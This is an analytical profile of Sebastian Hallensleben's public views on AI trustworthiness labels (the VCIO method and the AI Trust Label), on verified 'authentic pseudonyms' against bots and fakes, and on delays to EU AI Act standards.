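# Sebastian Hallensleben's public views on AI trustworthiness, disinformation and digital authenticity

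## Hallensleben's background and the case for measurable trustworthiness, to 2022

Sebastian Hallensleben is a German physicist turned digital policy specialist. His public work concerns how to tell whether an AI system deserves trust and how people online can know whom and what to believe. An interest in astronomy led him to physics, according to Table.Media's *Sebastian Hallensleben* (2021), and after a doctorate he turned to digital subjects. The OECD's profile page, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, lists work on IT development and systems architecture for the finance and telecoms industries, on international infrastructure projects for waste, energy and drinking water, and on dialogue between researchers, companies and policymakers. He then headed digitalisation and AI at the VDE, Germany's association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, which combines a professional society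 of some 36,000 members with product testing and standards work.

In his slides *How standardisation brings AI trustworthiness into practice*, he listed several posts he held outside the association by autumn 2022. He chaired JTC 21, the joint committee that writes AI standards for the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, including those for the EU's AI Act. He also co-chaired an OECD working group on AI risk, belonged to UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics, and had a role in the Council of Europe's committee on AI, where the VDE was an observer. He later moved to Resaro, a company that tests AI systems.

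Trustworthiness means the properties of an AI system, person or source that justify relying on it. Trust is the act of relying, and people often trust things that do not deserve it. Hallensleben's work on both AI products and online content concerns trustworthiness. For online content, the worry is disinformation, which is false or misleading material that someone spreads to deceive. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, makes such material easy to create, and he proposed a scheme of verified pseudonyms in response.

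Standards matter to both subjects because of how European law uses them. An EU product law usually states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. Once the EU cites a finished standard in its Official Journal, the standard becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the related law. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act in April 2021 followed this pattern. In a magazine editorial, Hallensleben (2022) reported that the official EU mandate for AI standards had just arrived, and called such standards a foundation for the Act.

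### Principles that nobody could check

Hallensleben's first argument starts from the broad agreement that already existed on AI ethics principles. By 2020 governments, companies and researchers had published well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines, and nearly all named the same few values. A table in his slides covers 21 such documents, of which 17 mention privacy, 17 accountability and 17 fairness, but only four mention certification of AI products. He said in VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022) that "the big challenge is operationalizing those principles."

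The fullest statement of the argument is the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice*, published in April 2020. The VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, led the group. The report has seventeen authors, including computer scientists, philosophers and engineers. Hallensleben led the project and shared formal responsibility for the publication with Carla Hustedt of the foundation, but much of the intellectual material came from others. The philosopher Christoph Hubig had laid the groundwork for the measuring method, and the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig had devised the scheme for classifying risk. No chapter is credited to an individual, so the report's wording belongs to the group.

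The group argued that vague principles leave developers unsure what to build and afraid of red tape, watchdogs unable to measure compliance, and lawmakers unsure what to write into law. It also argued that regulators cannot take good intentions for granted, although a conscientious developer may follow a principle that nobody measures.

Hallensleben's slides describe two other ways a standard could deal with ethics. It could contain explicit moral rules, for example that a child's life counts for more than an old person's, or it could cover only procedures, such as having an ethics board. The group thought procedures alone would invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments, and would move sensitive decisions into closed committees. Hallensleben preferred a standardised description of the system itself, with ratings such as A for privacy,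 D for transparency and B for fairness. The group still kept some procedural requirements, because the harm an AI system does depends partly on the organisation around it.

### From a value to a grade

The method is called VCIO, after its four levels. A value is a general ethical concern, such as transparency. Criteria define what fulfils or violates the value. Since an assessor usually cannot see directly whether a system meets a criterion, each criterion has indicators, phrased as questions. The observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst.

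For example, one criterion under the value of transparency is disclosure of where a system's training data sets come from. An indicator for that criterion is the question "Is the data's origin documented?" The best answer is full logging of all training and operating data, with version control. A lower-ranked answer is logging through an intermediary such as the data supplier, and the lowest is no logging or control of any kind. The 2020 report ranks these answers by colour. The specification that followed in 2022 grades a slightly different set by letter. An A requires structured data sheets detailing who collected the data, by what method, and how they handled it, while a G means that nobody documented the origin.

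The group stressed that no level follows logically from the one above it, and illustrated this with Hubig's example of a lake. Everyone wants good water quality, but people who drink from the lake want little phosphate in it, while those who fish want more, because the fish population needs it. Choosing a criterion for water quality therefore means favouring one of these uses over the other.

The group considered two ways to combine many answers into one letter per value, on a scale of five to seven levels. Averaging works like school marks, where a good test makes up for a bad one. Minimum requirements work like water ratings, where a bad phosphate level lowers the result however good the salt level is. The group recommended minimum requirements because it considered every indicator necessary. It reasoned that a maker who looks for bias and then leaves it in place has achieved no more than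 one who never looked. It acknowledged that makers would have little reason to improve a single indicator beyond the minimum, and suggested adding a plus sign to the grade for those who did.

The resulting letter grades do not depend on what the system is used for. Software that predicts reoffending gets the same grades whether a court uses it in parole hearings or a prison service uses it to plan a convict's reintegration. A separate risk matrix determines how good the grades have to be. One axis is the intensity of the potential harm, which covers effects on fundamental rights, the number of people affected and the effect on society. The other is how far people depend on the decision, based on whether a human filters it, whether they can switch to another system and whether they can challenge the result. The same recommendation algorithm is therefore low risk when it is used to pick clothing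 adverts and high risk when it is used to control access to medicines.

The matrix yields five classes. Class 0, where the group expected most AI systems to fall, needs no rating. A regulator might demand at least a B on every value for class 2. Class 4 is for uses where no AI is permitted, such as autonomous weapons. Regulators would decide which uses belong in each class. The European Commission's white paper of February 2020 had split AI uses into high and low risk, and the group told the Commission that two classes were too few.

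### The specification and the label

On 25 April 2022 the VDE published the method as VDE SPEC 90012, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. Hauschke and Hildebrandt wrote the text, and Hallensleben led the project. Christoph Peylo of Bosch and Dirk Slama of the Digital Trust Forum initiated it, and the project group included experts from Siemens, SAP, BASF, the testing company TÜV Süd and several universities. The specification covers five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. The 2020 report had six values. Justice became fairness, and environmental sustainability no longer has its own letter rating but is a criterion under fairness.

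The specification also averages grades, a less visible change that matters more. Each letter from A to G becomes a score from 0 to 6. The assessor averages the indicator scores under a criterion, rounds the result and turns it back into a letter, then does the same with the criteria to grade the value. Some indicators override their criterion's average. A G on a "negative anchor" gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a "positive anchor" gives it an A.

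In the training-data example, the criterion on documentation of data sets has two indicators, one on the data's origin and one on whether anyone has analysed and documented its characteristics, including its potential for bias. A maker who documents the origin perfectly but has nothing to show on the second indicator scores 0 and 6, which average to 3, a D. If the other three transparency criteria all earn an A, the average for transparency is 0.75, which rounds to 1, and the product gets a B. Under a strict minimum rule of the kind the group recommended in 2020, the missing analysis would have held the grade down. The specification's chapter on aggregation gives no reason for the switch to averaging.

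The AI Trust Label was to present these grades on a short data sheet attached to the product. "We're using the well-known energy efficiency labels for household appliances as a model," Hallensleben said in *Trust in AI*, an article in the VDE's magazine (Strehlitz, 2022). A bank choosing software for credit applications could compare transparency grades. The specification sets no minimum grades, but lawmakers could set them for a given purpose.

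The group's first idea, in 2020, was that grades A to D would need an independent assessor, while manufacturers could declare grades E to G themselves. In Hallensleben's 2022 slides, companies can either declare a grade themselves after an in-house evaluation or get an audit from an approved certification body. Neither option is tied to particular grades, so a company could apparently give itself an A. Members of a planned "AI Trust Alliance" would license the label and list their products in a public database.

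There is little evidence that anyone used the label. In October 2022 the VDE and Confiance.ai, a French consortium that includes Airbus, Renault and Thales, agreed to create a joint label by 2023. Hallensleben predicted that "only those products that carry the label will ultimately succeed in the market". In July 2023 *Operationalising Trust* (Hallensleben, 2023) still marked the alliance as under construction. That September, Kosslers (2023), in slides for the German standards organisation DKE, described the VDE as developing a template for the label. The VDE's current web page on AI offers the specification free, as well as independent audits and a voluntary standard for low-risk AI that the VDE (2025) and partners developed in the MISSION KI project. The page does not mention the AI Trust Label, and neither the page nor the 2023 slides name a product that carries one. The method has had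 some recognition, as the OECD lists the 2020 report in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

### What the letters measure

A maker can earn good grades under this scheme by keeping good records, and in some places the specification counts records instead of conduct. One privacy indicator concerns whether outsiders can extract personal data from the system. If they can do so easily but a public report tells users what is at risk, the product ranks above one whose maker has taken no measures. The report is of some use to a careful buyer but does not help the people whose data leaks.

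Hallensleben acknowledged this in the case of transparency. In VDE dialog's *AI automates human decisions* (2022), he distinguished transparency, which in the specification means accessible and comprehensible documentation of data and algorithms, from explainability, the ability to say why a system made a particular decision. A bank can disclose the data behind its lending software and still be unable to tell an applicant why it refused the loan. He said it was not even certain that such explanations are possible for neural networks. The specification is broader than his description, since it also grades explainability as one indicator among several. He also said that one can show statistically, over many decisions, whether a system treats certain groups worse. Parts of the specification do assess conduct, with indicators on penetration tests, fallback mechanisms and monitoring in operation.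 The objection is therefore stronger against particular indicators than against the whole method.

Averaging is harder to defend. One of the three privacy criteria has a single indicator, compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A company that breaks this law gets a G on that criterion, but if it gets an A on the other two, its average is 2 and the product earns a C for privacy. That combination is unlikely in practice but possible, and the rule that all criteria count equally is itself a moral judgement.

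Choosing the observables is another. In the 2020 report's table for justice, the top answer on bias requires both demographic parity and equality of odds. For a lender, demographic parity means approving the same share of applicants in every group. Equality of odds means that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval, *t*, in every group, and that those who would default have the same chance, *f*, in every group. If a share *p* of one group would repay and a share *q* of another, equality of odds makes their approval rates differ by (*t* − *f*)(*p* − *q*). The difference is zero only if both groups would repay at the same rate, or if the lender approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which makes its predictions useless. So for many real populations, no useful system could qualify for the top answer, and somebody has to decide which kind of fairness to relax.

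The group had a reply to this kind of objection. It wrote that the "normative load" runs through all four levels, called its tables work in progress, and said that the people concerned would have to negotiate the details. It also gave each value a separate letter, so nobody has to trade privacy against reliability in a single score. This is a good but limited answer, because it depends heavily on who negotiates. Hallensleben's slides define standardisation as building consensus "among all relevant stakeholders". The 2022 specification came from a consortium format that does not require all stakeholders to take part, and the VDE released no draft beforehand. The specification's project group included companies, academics and a think tank, but no consumer association or trade union.

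Hallensleben consistently declined to let the standard decide what level is good enough. In his 2023 slides he called that "a political decision, taken differently in every jurisdiction". When pressed for his personal opinion in the 2022 interview, he called the Commission's first list of prohibited uses a very good starting point. He said he would not want to live in a society that routinely recognises every face on the street, and he objected equally to social network feeds designed to steer masses of users in a particular direction. He added that the political process, not standardisation, should settle even these limits.

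## The 2022 proposal for verified pseudonyms against bots and fakes

A label on an AI product works because the product has a maker who can answer for it, but many online posts and reviews come from accounts with unknown owners. By 2021, software could run such accounts convincingly. Table.Media's August 2021 profile of Hallensleben gives his position in its headline, *Sebastian Hallensleben: "We need an identity infrastructure"*. The same year, the VDE and two German federal ministries held a conference on the subject, which interface announced in *Fachkonferenz „Vertrauen im Zeitalter KI-gestützter Bots und Fakes“* (2021).

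*Trust in the European digital space in the age of automated bots and fakes* (Hallensleben, 2022) contains the full argument. Hallensleben chaired the working group behind the report and edited the text, but the claims are those of the whole group, which had eight other members. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on technical standards, published it on 3 February 2022. A European Commission official wrote a supportive foreword, but the report does not bind the Commission. StandICT.eu had asked the group to summarise the threat from automated fakes and bots, describe how standards could help counter it and identify gaps, so the report was always likely to call for new standards.

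### Why detection would not be enough

The group began by describing what the tools of the time could do. One website showed a new photograph of a non-existent person each time the page was reloaded. GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI, turned bullet points into a business email, and could also have turned a list of product features into a batch of reviews. Another demonstration took a brief prompt and produced a LinkedIn-like profile of an invented person, with basic chat. The group called this the "tipping point" between fabricating content and fabricating whole people. It expected campaigns like those of Russia's Internet Research Agency to become much easier to run and harder to counter. The EU's action plan against disinformation came shortly before these tools.

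The report's philosophical chapter defines disinformation more narrowly than usual. It calls deception misinformation when the aim is to make people believe something false, and disinformation when the aim is to create general mistrust. Disinformation has succeeded once people "no longer know what else to believe". By that definition, a flood of bots can do harm even if nobody believes any one of them.

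The group did not say how many bots there already were, and it acknowledged the argument that the consequences had not yet appeared on a broad scale. Gallwitz, a professor in Nuremberg, doubted the existing evidence altogether. In *The Rise and Fall of "Social Bot" Research*, Gallwitz (2021) argued that the supposed bots in well-known studies were "almost exclusively normal people" whom researchers had misclassified. Gallwitz had described the studies' methodological problems a year earlier in a written statement, *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“* (Gallwitz, 2020). The group answered doubts of this kind by saying that the means existed, that actors with commercial or political motives existed, and that a standard takes three to four years to write. This is a reasonable case for starting early, but it does not show that bots were already a large part of the problem.

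The group next argued that detection is in an "unwinnable arms race", because AI can learn to spot fakes but can also learn to remove the clues that give them away. Bots were already good at brief exchanges, which make up much of online life, and the group expected them to manage longer relationships in time. Fact-checking takes too much human effort to keep up with automated output. Telling users to check their sources shifts the burden to people who lack the time, the resources or sometimes the will. The group still thought all these measures valuable, and recommended teaching children to spot fakes.

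"Unwinnable" is too strong for the report's evidence, which includes no detection rates over time. The weaker claim that detection is not enough on its own is easier to accept, because a forger who can test a fake against a detector can keep changing it until it passes. The defender also has to catch a large share of the fakes, while the forger needs only some to get through.

### Three accounts of trust

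The report then compares three views on when it is reasonable to believe what other people tell us. This chapter draws heavily on the work of Andreas Kaminski, one of the group's members.

On the epistemic account, trust is a prediction. I count how often someone has told the truth, or look for signs such as a tone of voice, and trust accordingly. But I can check very few statements myself. If I rely on a journalist to check a politician, I need a reason to trust the journalist, and so on without end. Detection software has the same problem, since its users must trust it. The account also gets some cases wrong. A burglar who has logged the times of police patrols can predict when the police will stay away, but we would hardly call that trusting them.

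The normative account starts from the relationship between speaker and listener. A speaker vouches for what they say and takes responsibility for it, which explains why a lie hurts us rather than just surprising us. But the account offers no way to tell who deserves trust, and its justification for trusting someone is ultimately circular ("B trusts A because B trusts A").

The third account treats trustworthiness as a virtue. People must show it in their behaviour, and do so because they value being trustworthy. The person who trusts them must share that value. This account again treats conduct as evidence, without reducing trust to prediction. It also leaves room for judgement about the situation, because blind trust is not a virtue.

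The group then moved quickly to technology. It wrote that all three accounts require establishing the identities of the people involved, though not necessarily their real names: "There can be no trust without identity". This is plausible, because a track record has to belong to someone and a promise needs someone to keep it. But a username that somebody has kept for ten years also meets those requirements. A verified pseudonym additionally shows that a human stands behind the account and has no second account there. The argument for needing this comes from the problem of bots, and the philosophy adds little support. Proof of humanity is also a sign of the epistemic kind, which readers accept because they trust whoever issued it.

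### The missing quadrant

Compulsory real names would work against bots, and the group said so. It rejected them because the price in privacy and civil liberties was too high. Whistleblowers and people under authoritarian governments need to hide their names, and others want to keep their professional and private opinions apart. Ordinary anonymity protects all of them, but leaves them competing for attention with bots that might drown them out. The group put these options in a diagram with four fields:

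| | Real name public | Real name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Verified as a person** | Verified real name, as with Twitter's tick at the time | Authentic pseudonym |
| **Not verified** | A name that may belong to a human or a bot | Ordinary anonymity |

The group coined the term "authentic pseudonym" for the field at the top right, which it considered missing. By definition, an authentic pseudonym certainly belongs to a physical person but nobody can trace it to that person, and each person can have only one in a given context, such as a platform. A person can have different pseudonyms on different platforms, but it should be impossible, ideally for cryptographic reasons, to discover that two of them belong to the same person. Otherwise, someone who combined that person's behaviour across many sites could often identify them. The group's slogan for the result was "One Person, One Voice".

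The second property fits badly with one of the group's own reasons for anonymity. A teacher who wants to discuss schools under one name and politics under another could do so on two platforms but not on one. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (2025), a later technical paper, describes a looser version in which each platform allows one account per person or "a few", with the platform deciding how many that is. The paper says this could be an effective technical way to deal with sock puppets, the multiple fake accounts of a single person. A limit of three would help the teacher, but it would also let a manipulator get three accounts from every identity instead of one.

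### From an identity to a pseudonym

The report's general framework is self-sovereign identity, a term that the technologist Christopher Allen coined in 2016. In older systems, either each organisation keeps its own identity records, which attract thieves, or a company such as Google or Facebook handles logins for many sites and gains power over its users' data. Self-sovereign identity has three roles. An issuer, such as a public authority, attests to a fact about someone. That person, the holder, keeps the attestation, usually in a wallet app on a phone, and decides when to show it. A verifier confirms that it is genuine. An online alcohol shop can then check that a customer is old enough without learning their name or date of birth, and the issuer does not learn where they shopped.

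This alone does not stop one person from opening many accounts, because a holder who proves only "I am a person" could do so a thousand times and appear as a thousand people. The platform needs a token that stays the same each time a person returns but is different on every other platform. The report compares three ways to produce one.

The German identity card already had this function, called Restricted Identification. BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, specifies it in its technical guideline TR-03110. The formula is short. As Bender, Dagdelen and colleagues (2012), in *Domain-Specific Pseudonymous Signatures for the German Identity Card*, explain, the chip holds a random secret number *x* and each service provider has its own certified value *R*. The chip calculates

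pseudonym = *H*(*R*ˣ),

where *H* is a hash function, which scrambles a value in a way that nobody can practically reverse. The calculation takes place in a mathematical group, a set of numbers with a special rule for multiplication.

In a toy example with invented numbers, the card's secret is 6 and the card keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. For a platform with *R* = 2, it calculates 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18. For a platform with *R* = 3, it calculates 3⁶ = 729, which leaves 16. If the hash is left out, the first platform receives 18 every time this card returns, and the second always receives 16. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 6 by trial and error. With the very large numbers on real cards, linking the two pseudonyms would mean solving a version of the Diffie-Hellman problem, which cryptographers assume is infeasible.

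The group listed other advantages: the cryptography was mature, a standard existed and the same card could also prove a real name. However, no other country's cards had the function yet, many Europeans were reluctant to use ID cards online, and developers found the system hard to adopt. BSI's *German eID based on Extended Access Control v2* (2017) shows part of the reason. A provider must apply for an authorisation certificate and run or connect to a special server, and the user needs a card reader or a suitable phone and a six-digit PIN.

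The same document describes the pseudonym as "service- and card-specific", so a replacement card yields a new one. Honest users then have to link the new card to their old accounts, while a banned user who gets a new card can return undetected. The report does not mention that the German system therefore does not fully meet the group's second condition, one pseudonym per person.

Copying the old secret onto the new card would solve this, but someone would have to keep a copy of the secret. Anyone with a list of citizens' secrets could calculate their pseudonyms for any platform and look up who wrote what. Even without such a list, users have to trust the card's issuer, as the group noted. In the scheme that Bender and colleagues analyse, the authority generates the secrets, so users are untraceable only if it doesn't keep them. The limit on the number of pseudonyms depends partly on the chip's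 physical protection. In the extended version of the protocol, which adds signatures, this protection is meant to stop two users from extracting the secrets from their chips and together working out the authority's key.

The second option was to calculate pseudonyms from the contents of an identity wallet, typically a verified real name. The group liked that this fit the EU's planned digital identity and thought it could work worldwide, even in countries without trustworthy institutions. But several competing designs existed, some needed a trusted third party to do the calculation, and a useful rollout would probably take years.

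For the third, large companies such as Apple, Google, Facebook and Amazon would supply the identities, since they know with some certainty who many of their customers are. An independent trustee would turn each identity into pseudonyms. Nearly everyone already has such an account, and the software would be convenient. The group saw many drawbacks, including conflict with European data protection policy and with the companies' advertising business. It did not list the problem that somebody with both an Apple and a Google account could get two pseudonyms for the same platform, unless the trustees privately compared real names. Wallets with several issuers have the same problem. Limiting people to one pseudonym per platform requires a register that lists each person once, and governments are the most likely to have one.

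### Ten thousand accounts and one ban

Suppose an operator wants 10,000 accounts on one platform to make a fringe opinion look popular. If an ordinary account costs 50 cents to set up, the whole set costs €5,000. If the platform blocks 500 accounts a week, replacing them costs €250 a week.

Once the platform requires authentic pseudonyms, better software no longer helps the operator, who needs 10,000 people with valid credentials. If each person rents one out for €20, the operator pays €200,000, and replacing the accounts lost each week takes 500 new people and another €10,000. The proposal's main strength is that it makes the cost of a fake crowd rise with the number of real people whose credentials it uses.

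The operator could spread the cost across platforms. Each rented credential produces a different pseudonym on each platform, so the same 10,000 people could supply five platforms with 50,000 accounts at €4 each. The platforms could not detect this by comparing pseudonyms, because the design prevents it. How often a platform asks for proof would also matter. If it asks only at registration, the card's owner has to help only once, and the operator can run the account from then on.

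Authentic pseudonyms would also help platforms enforce bans. If a platform blocks someone for calling for mass murder, the group's example, that person can currently open another account. With an authentic pseudonym, a second registration would produce the same token as the first, and the platform would refuse it. The group called this a "crucial side benefit" that would help platforms meet their legal duties. Other platforms would see different tokens, so they would not know about the ban.

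### Provenance and a task for governments

A pseudonym identifies an account, but someone can copy a video from the account that first posted it and spread it without any sign of its origin. The group therefore also recommended standards "for connecting information back to its source or originator". Such standards would establish provenance, which is verifiable information about who or what made a piece of content and how it was changed. Combined with pseudonyms, provenance would let a reader see that a report came from the same unnamed source who had been right several times before. The group's report covers provenance in far less detail than identity and does not explain how to record later changes to a picture or text. The group asked how tying information to everyone in its distribution chain would affect privacy and free expression, but left the question open.

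Hallensleben and the other members made 20 recommendations. They wanted policymakers to make governments responsible for the infrastructure for pseudonymous identities, as they are for real names, and to include it in the EU's work on digital identity, online platforms and AI. Public bodies would test "One Person, One Voice" in petitions and consultations, where counting each person once matters most. Other pilots would cover product reviews, political debate and journalism. The European standards bodies would set up a focus group and write standards for bot-resistant pseudonyms. The group imagined decentralised tools that would help people judge for themselves who is reliable and allow them to reach different verdicts. It did not want an official reliability score.

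### Objections to the design

According to a footnote in the report, thieves can abuse some stolen credentials, but not enough "to supply mass-fabricated bots". This is fairly convincing, at least for a card that also needs a PIN. Renting is a harder problem because the owner cooperates, and someone who never uses a platform loses nothing by lending out their one pseudonym there. The group did not discuss renting, though it did ask how to minimise "gaming" and how people could recover a compromised pseudonym. A small state-funded operation could probably still rent the credentials it needed.

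Verified people can also lie, or paste in text that an AI wrote for them. An authentic pseudonym shows who may hold an account, but not who wrote what is posted there. The group listed disinformation from real people among its open questions, but the problem is larger than that suggests. If Gallwitz is right that most supposed bots were ordinary people, the scheme would have left most of those accounts in place. Troll farm employees are real people too, and each could still have one account per platform, though that would be a considerable reduction if each had been running dozens.

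The group asked how a system could cover the "significant portion" of the world's population who have no passport, school or tax records, but had no answer. Some designs need no documents, such as "pseudonym parties", where everyone who turns up in person receives one anonymous token. Users have to do much more than they would with a phone app. Until such a design works at scale, a platform that requires authentic pseudonyms would exclude people without documents who could have joined with an ordinary username.

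The group was also vague about whether anyone would have to use verified pseudonyms. If they are optional, bots remain and readers need some way to filter them out. If a dominant platform requires them, a permanent ban becomes a serious penalty. Few people would object to a ban in the report's example, a call for mass murder, but platforms also block accounts by mistake or for breaking minor rules. At present, people who are blocked can open a new account, which serves as a crude form of appeal. The group thought its approach balanced free expression with action against hate speech, but it proposed no time limit on bans, no right of appeal and no outside body to review them. These safeguards would be easy to add to the rules around the system, and a government that built the infrastructure could insist on them.

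## Views on general-purpose AI, self-regulation and standards, 2022 to 2026

Hallensleben's working group wanted governments to take charge of online identity. For AI products, he favoured the EU's usual division of work between lawmakers and standards bodies. In *How we shape the future together with AI*, a July 2022 editorial for the VDE's magazine, he wrote that AI "needs to be molded by human norms". He also asked how Germany and Europe could apply their careful handling of fundamental rights to AI without getting stuck in red tape and chasing "the illusion of total risk avoidance".

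These two wishes are compatible if a standard specifies how much is enough, because companies then don't need to document everything just to be safe. But the editorial is short and doesn't name any rule that Hallensleben would drop or any level of risk that he would accept.

### Testing a model without a fixed purpose

ChatGPT appeared five months later. It ran on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks, including ones its developer did not plan for. Hallensleben has said less about the dangers of such models as products than about the fakes people make with them. In *Generative AI and international standardization* (Hallensleben, 2025), which he finished in late 2024, he called generative AI a "particularly egregious" case of technology outrunning the law. The one danger he described there at any length was a flood of fake content and invented people that nobody can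 reliably detect.

Standards were also behind. JTC 21 had no work items on generative AI because the Commission had drafted its standards request before such models entered the AI Act. Standards committees also usually wait for a technology to stabilise, and generative AI kept changing. Hallensleben thought the capabilities of large language models might have started to level off, but they had not. The engineers the committees needed worked for companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta, which he described as "singularly focused on competition". The standards he thought possible included test methods for generative models, measures of their energy and resource use, and rules on when to mark content as AI-generated.

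The VDE and the German state of Hesse set up the AI Quality & Testing Hub to help work out what to test in AI systems. In *VDE and State of Hesse open AI Quality & Testing Hub*, a VDE dialog article from about February 2023, Hallensleben said that experts had not yet agreed on how to judge an AI system's quality, and that testers lacked both tools and "standards to certify against". He added that neural networks are largely black boxes, and that a few small strips of tape on a stop sign can make an AI read it as a 50 km/h sign.

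Traffic-sign software has a known task, so testers can collect signs, put tape on some of them and count the mistakes. With a general-purpose model, nobody knows in advance what users will ask or how much harm a wrong answer will do. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 98% of routine questions correctly and 70% of unusual ones. In a shop where 95% of questions are routine, it is right about 97% of the time. At a consumer advice service where only 20% are routine, it is right about 76% of the time, and each mistake may do more harm. A single score for the model would mislead at least one of these buyers.

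In slides from July 2023, however, the AI Quality & Testing Hub (2023) itself proposed a general ranking, a public leaderboard of language models including GPT-3.5, Claude, Llama 2 and the German model Luminous. The Hub would have tested them for factual correctness and robustness, using a test suite based on HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford University.

In *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond*, slides for a January talk in Nicosia, Hallensleben (2026) has since proposed a separate set of measures for each cluster of similar uses, such as customer-service chat, fraud detection or deepfake detection. Each set would have about two dozen indicators, with a handful of quality levels instead of a pass or fail, in language that managers and engineers both understand. Most of the ratings would come from automated technical tests "rather than reams of documentation".

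This is a change from the VCIO model, under which a system got the same grades regardless of its use and could earn some of them through good records alone. Technical tests would largely resolve the complaint about records.

The approach suits a company that already knows how it will use a model, but it is less helpful for assessing the model itself. A developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses cannot test it for every use, so much of the work falls to buyers, who often know less about it. Some dangers, such as the risk that a model will help with a cyberattack, are not tied to one use. Hallensleben's list of uses includes "agentic action", in which software carries out tasks by itself, but that category is almost as open-ended as the models themselves.

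### Companies vouching for themselves

By the time of the Nicosia talk, Hallensleben was Chief Trust Officer at Resaro, which sells independent tests of AI systems, so he had a commercial interest in buyers demanding measured quality. The slides on use-specific measures are marked as a Resaro company deck, though the title slide lists him first as chair of JTC 21. The job does not explain his view, because he was calling for measurable trustworthiness years before he joined the company.

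His clearest remark on companies that vouch for themselves comes from a 2025 panel reported in Sifted's *Quality is key*. Nobody would expect to buy a car, he said, just because its manufacturer called it great, safe and compliant with regulation, "but in AI that's exactly where we are right now". He was talking about what buyers need to know. He did not say whether the law should require outside tests of every AI company, and his public remarks on self-regulation are too few to show when he thinks such tests should be mandatory.

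At the same panel, he discussed an Air Canada chatbot that had wrongly offered a traveller a discount. The airline denied responsibility and lost in court. Hallensleben took the case as a sign that every business using AI needs safeguards. He said that purchasing departments ordinarily ask for proposals and compare them, but that companies lacked the means to compare AI products. Resaro was working with Singapore's government on benchmarks for deepfake detectors, but the article includes no test design or scores. Such scores would go out of date quickly, since a detector that catches last year's fakes may miss those from a new generator.

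Hallensleben accepts a role for voluntary measures. His Nicosia slides list the AI Act's voluntary codes of conduct and the AI Trust Alliance, a body then still under discussion that was meant to license the VDE's label, alongside the compulsory rules. The slides also describe compliance with regulation as "the expected baseline", above which companies should compete on quality.

### What a standard can settle

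Even that baseline relies largely on companies assessing themselves. The AI Act's strictest rules, short of outright bans, apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in education, the workplace and critical infrastructure. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, pointed out in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the providers of most such systems may assess their own compliance. A lot therefore depends on what the standards require.

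Hallensleben told the group that standards bodies tend to focus on process instead of outcome, which "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". A company could follow every prescribed step for finding bias and still sell a biased system. He made a related objection to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that large US companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt. He said it covers an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act covers products, and the two "do not fit together very well". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, this dispute delayed work on the European quality management standard by more than a year.

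In the Nicosia slides, Hallensleben described standardisation as producing both documents and the consensus that makes them legitimate. He had written in the 2025 paper that standardisation "is not democratic", and that its legitimacy therefore has to come from including everyone affected and working on a draft until nearly everyone can accept it.

That leaves little room for a committee to decide how much risk a society should tolerate, and Hallensleben has long said that such decisions are political. In practice, they are hard to keep out of standards. The AI Act requires the risk remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable". A standard that explains how to comply must either define "acceptable", which is a political choice, or leave each company to define it.

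### Missed deadlines

The standards request that Hallensleben welcomed in 2022 was a draft. The Commission formally issued it in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. On 1 August 2024, the day the AI Act entered into force, Brandstätter (2024), in *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says*, reported that Hallensleben expected the date to slip. The new target was the end of 2025, and the aim was to balance good standards against timely delivery. Brandstätter also mentioned a "certain tension" among experts who normally choose their own topics and pace but now had a list of topics and a deadline from the Commission.

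The Commission extended the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed that too. In October they adopted exceptional measures, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). According to the law firm CMS, these removed some stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. By Hallensleben's own account of legitimacy, that is a serious drawback. In his slides three months later, he still expected public consultation, mostly between November 2025 and May 2026, to lead to "mature content". He put a question mark after August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply.

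The EU then moved the date, partly because the standards were missing. Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

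The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one harmonised standard as published that month and the rest as still in development. This first standard covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems, so it is again mainly about process. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a Code of Practice, which does not give them a presumption of compliance.

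Hallensleben appears to have remained chair throughout. The Nicosia slides list him as chair in January 2026, and so does a speaker page, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, for a forum in Brussels that September. Speaker pages are often out of date, so this one is weak evidence that he was still chair at the end of the year.

### Who writes the standards

Companies may in effect regulate themselves again if they write the standards and then assess their own compliance. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people who took part in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, or 55% in total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and only 13, or 9%, came from civil society.

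The count relies mostly on LinkedIn profiles, and consultants have a business reason to advertise their membership. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. If it was exactly 200, the group missed 57 of them, and the share working for a company or consultancy could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 57 did, to about 68%, if all of them did. The Commission told the group that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. It added that civil society was better represented than in work on other safety laws.

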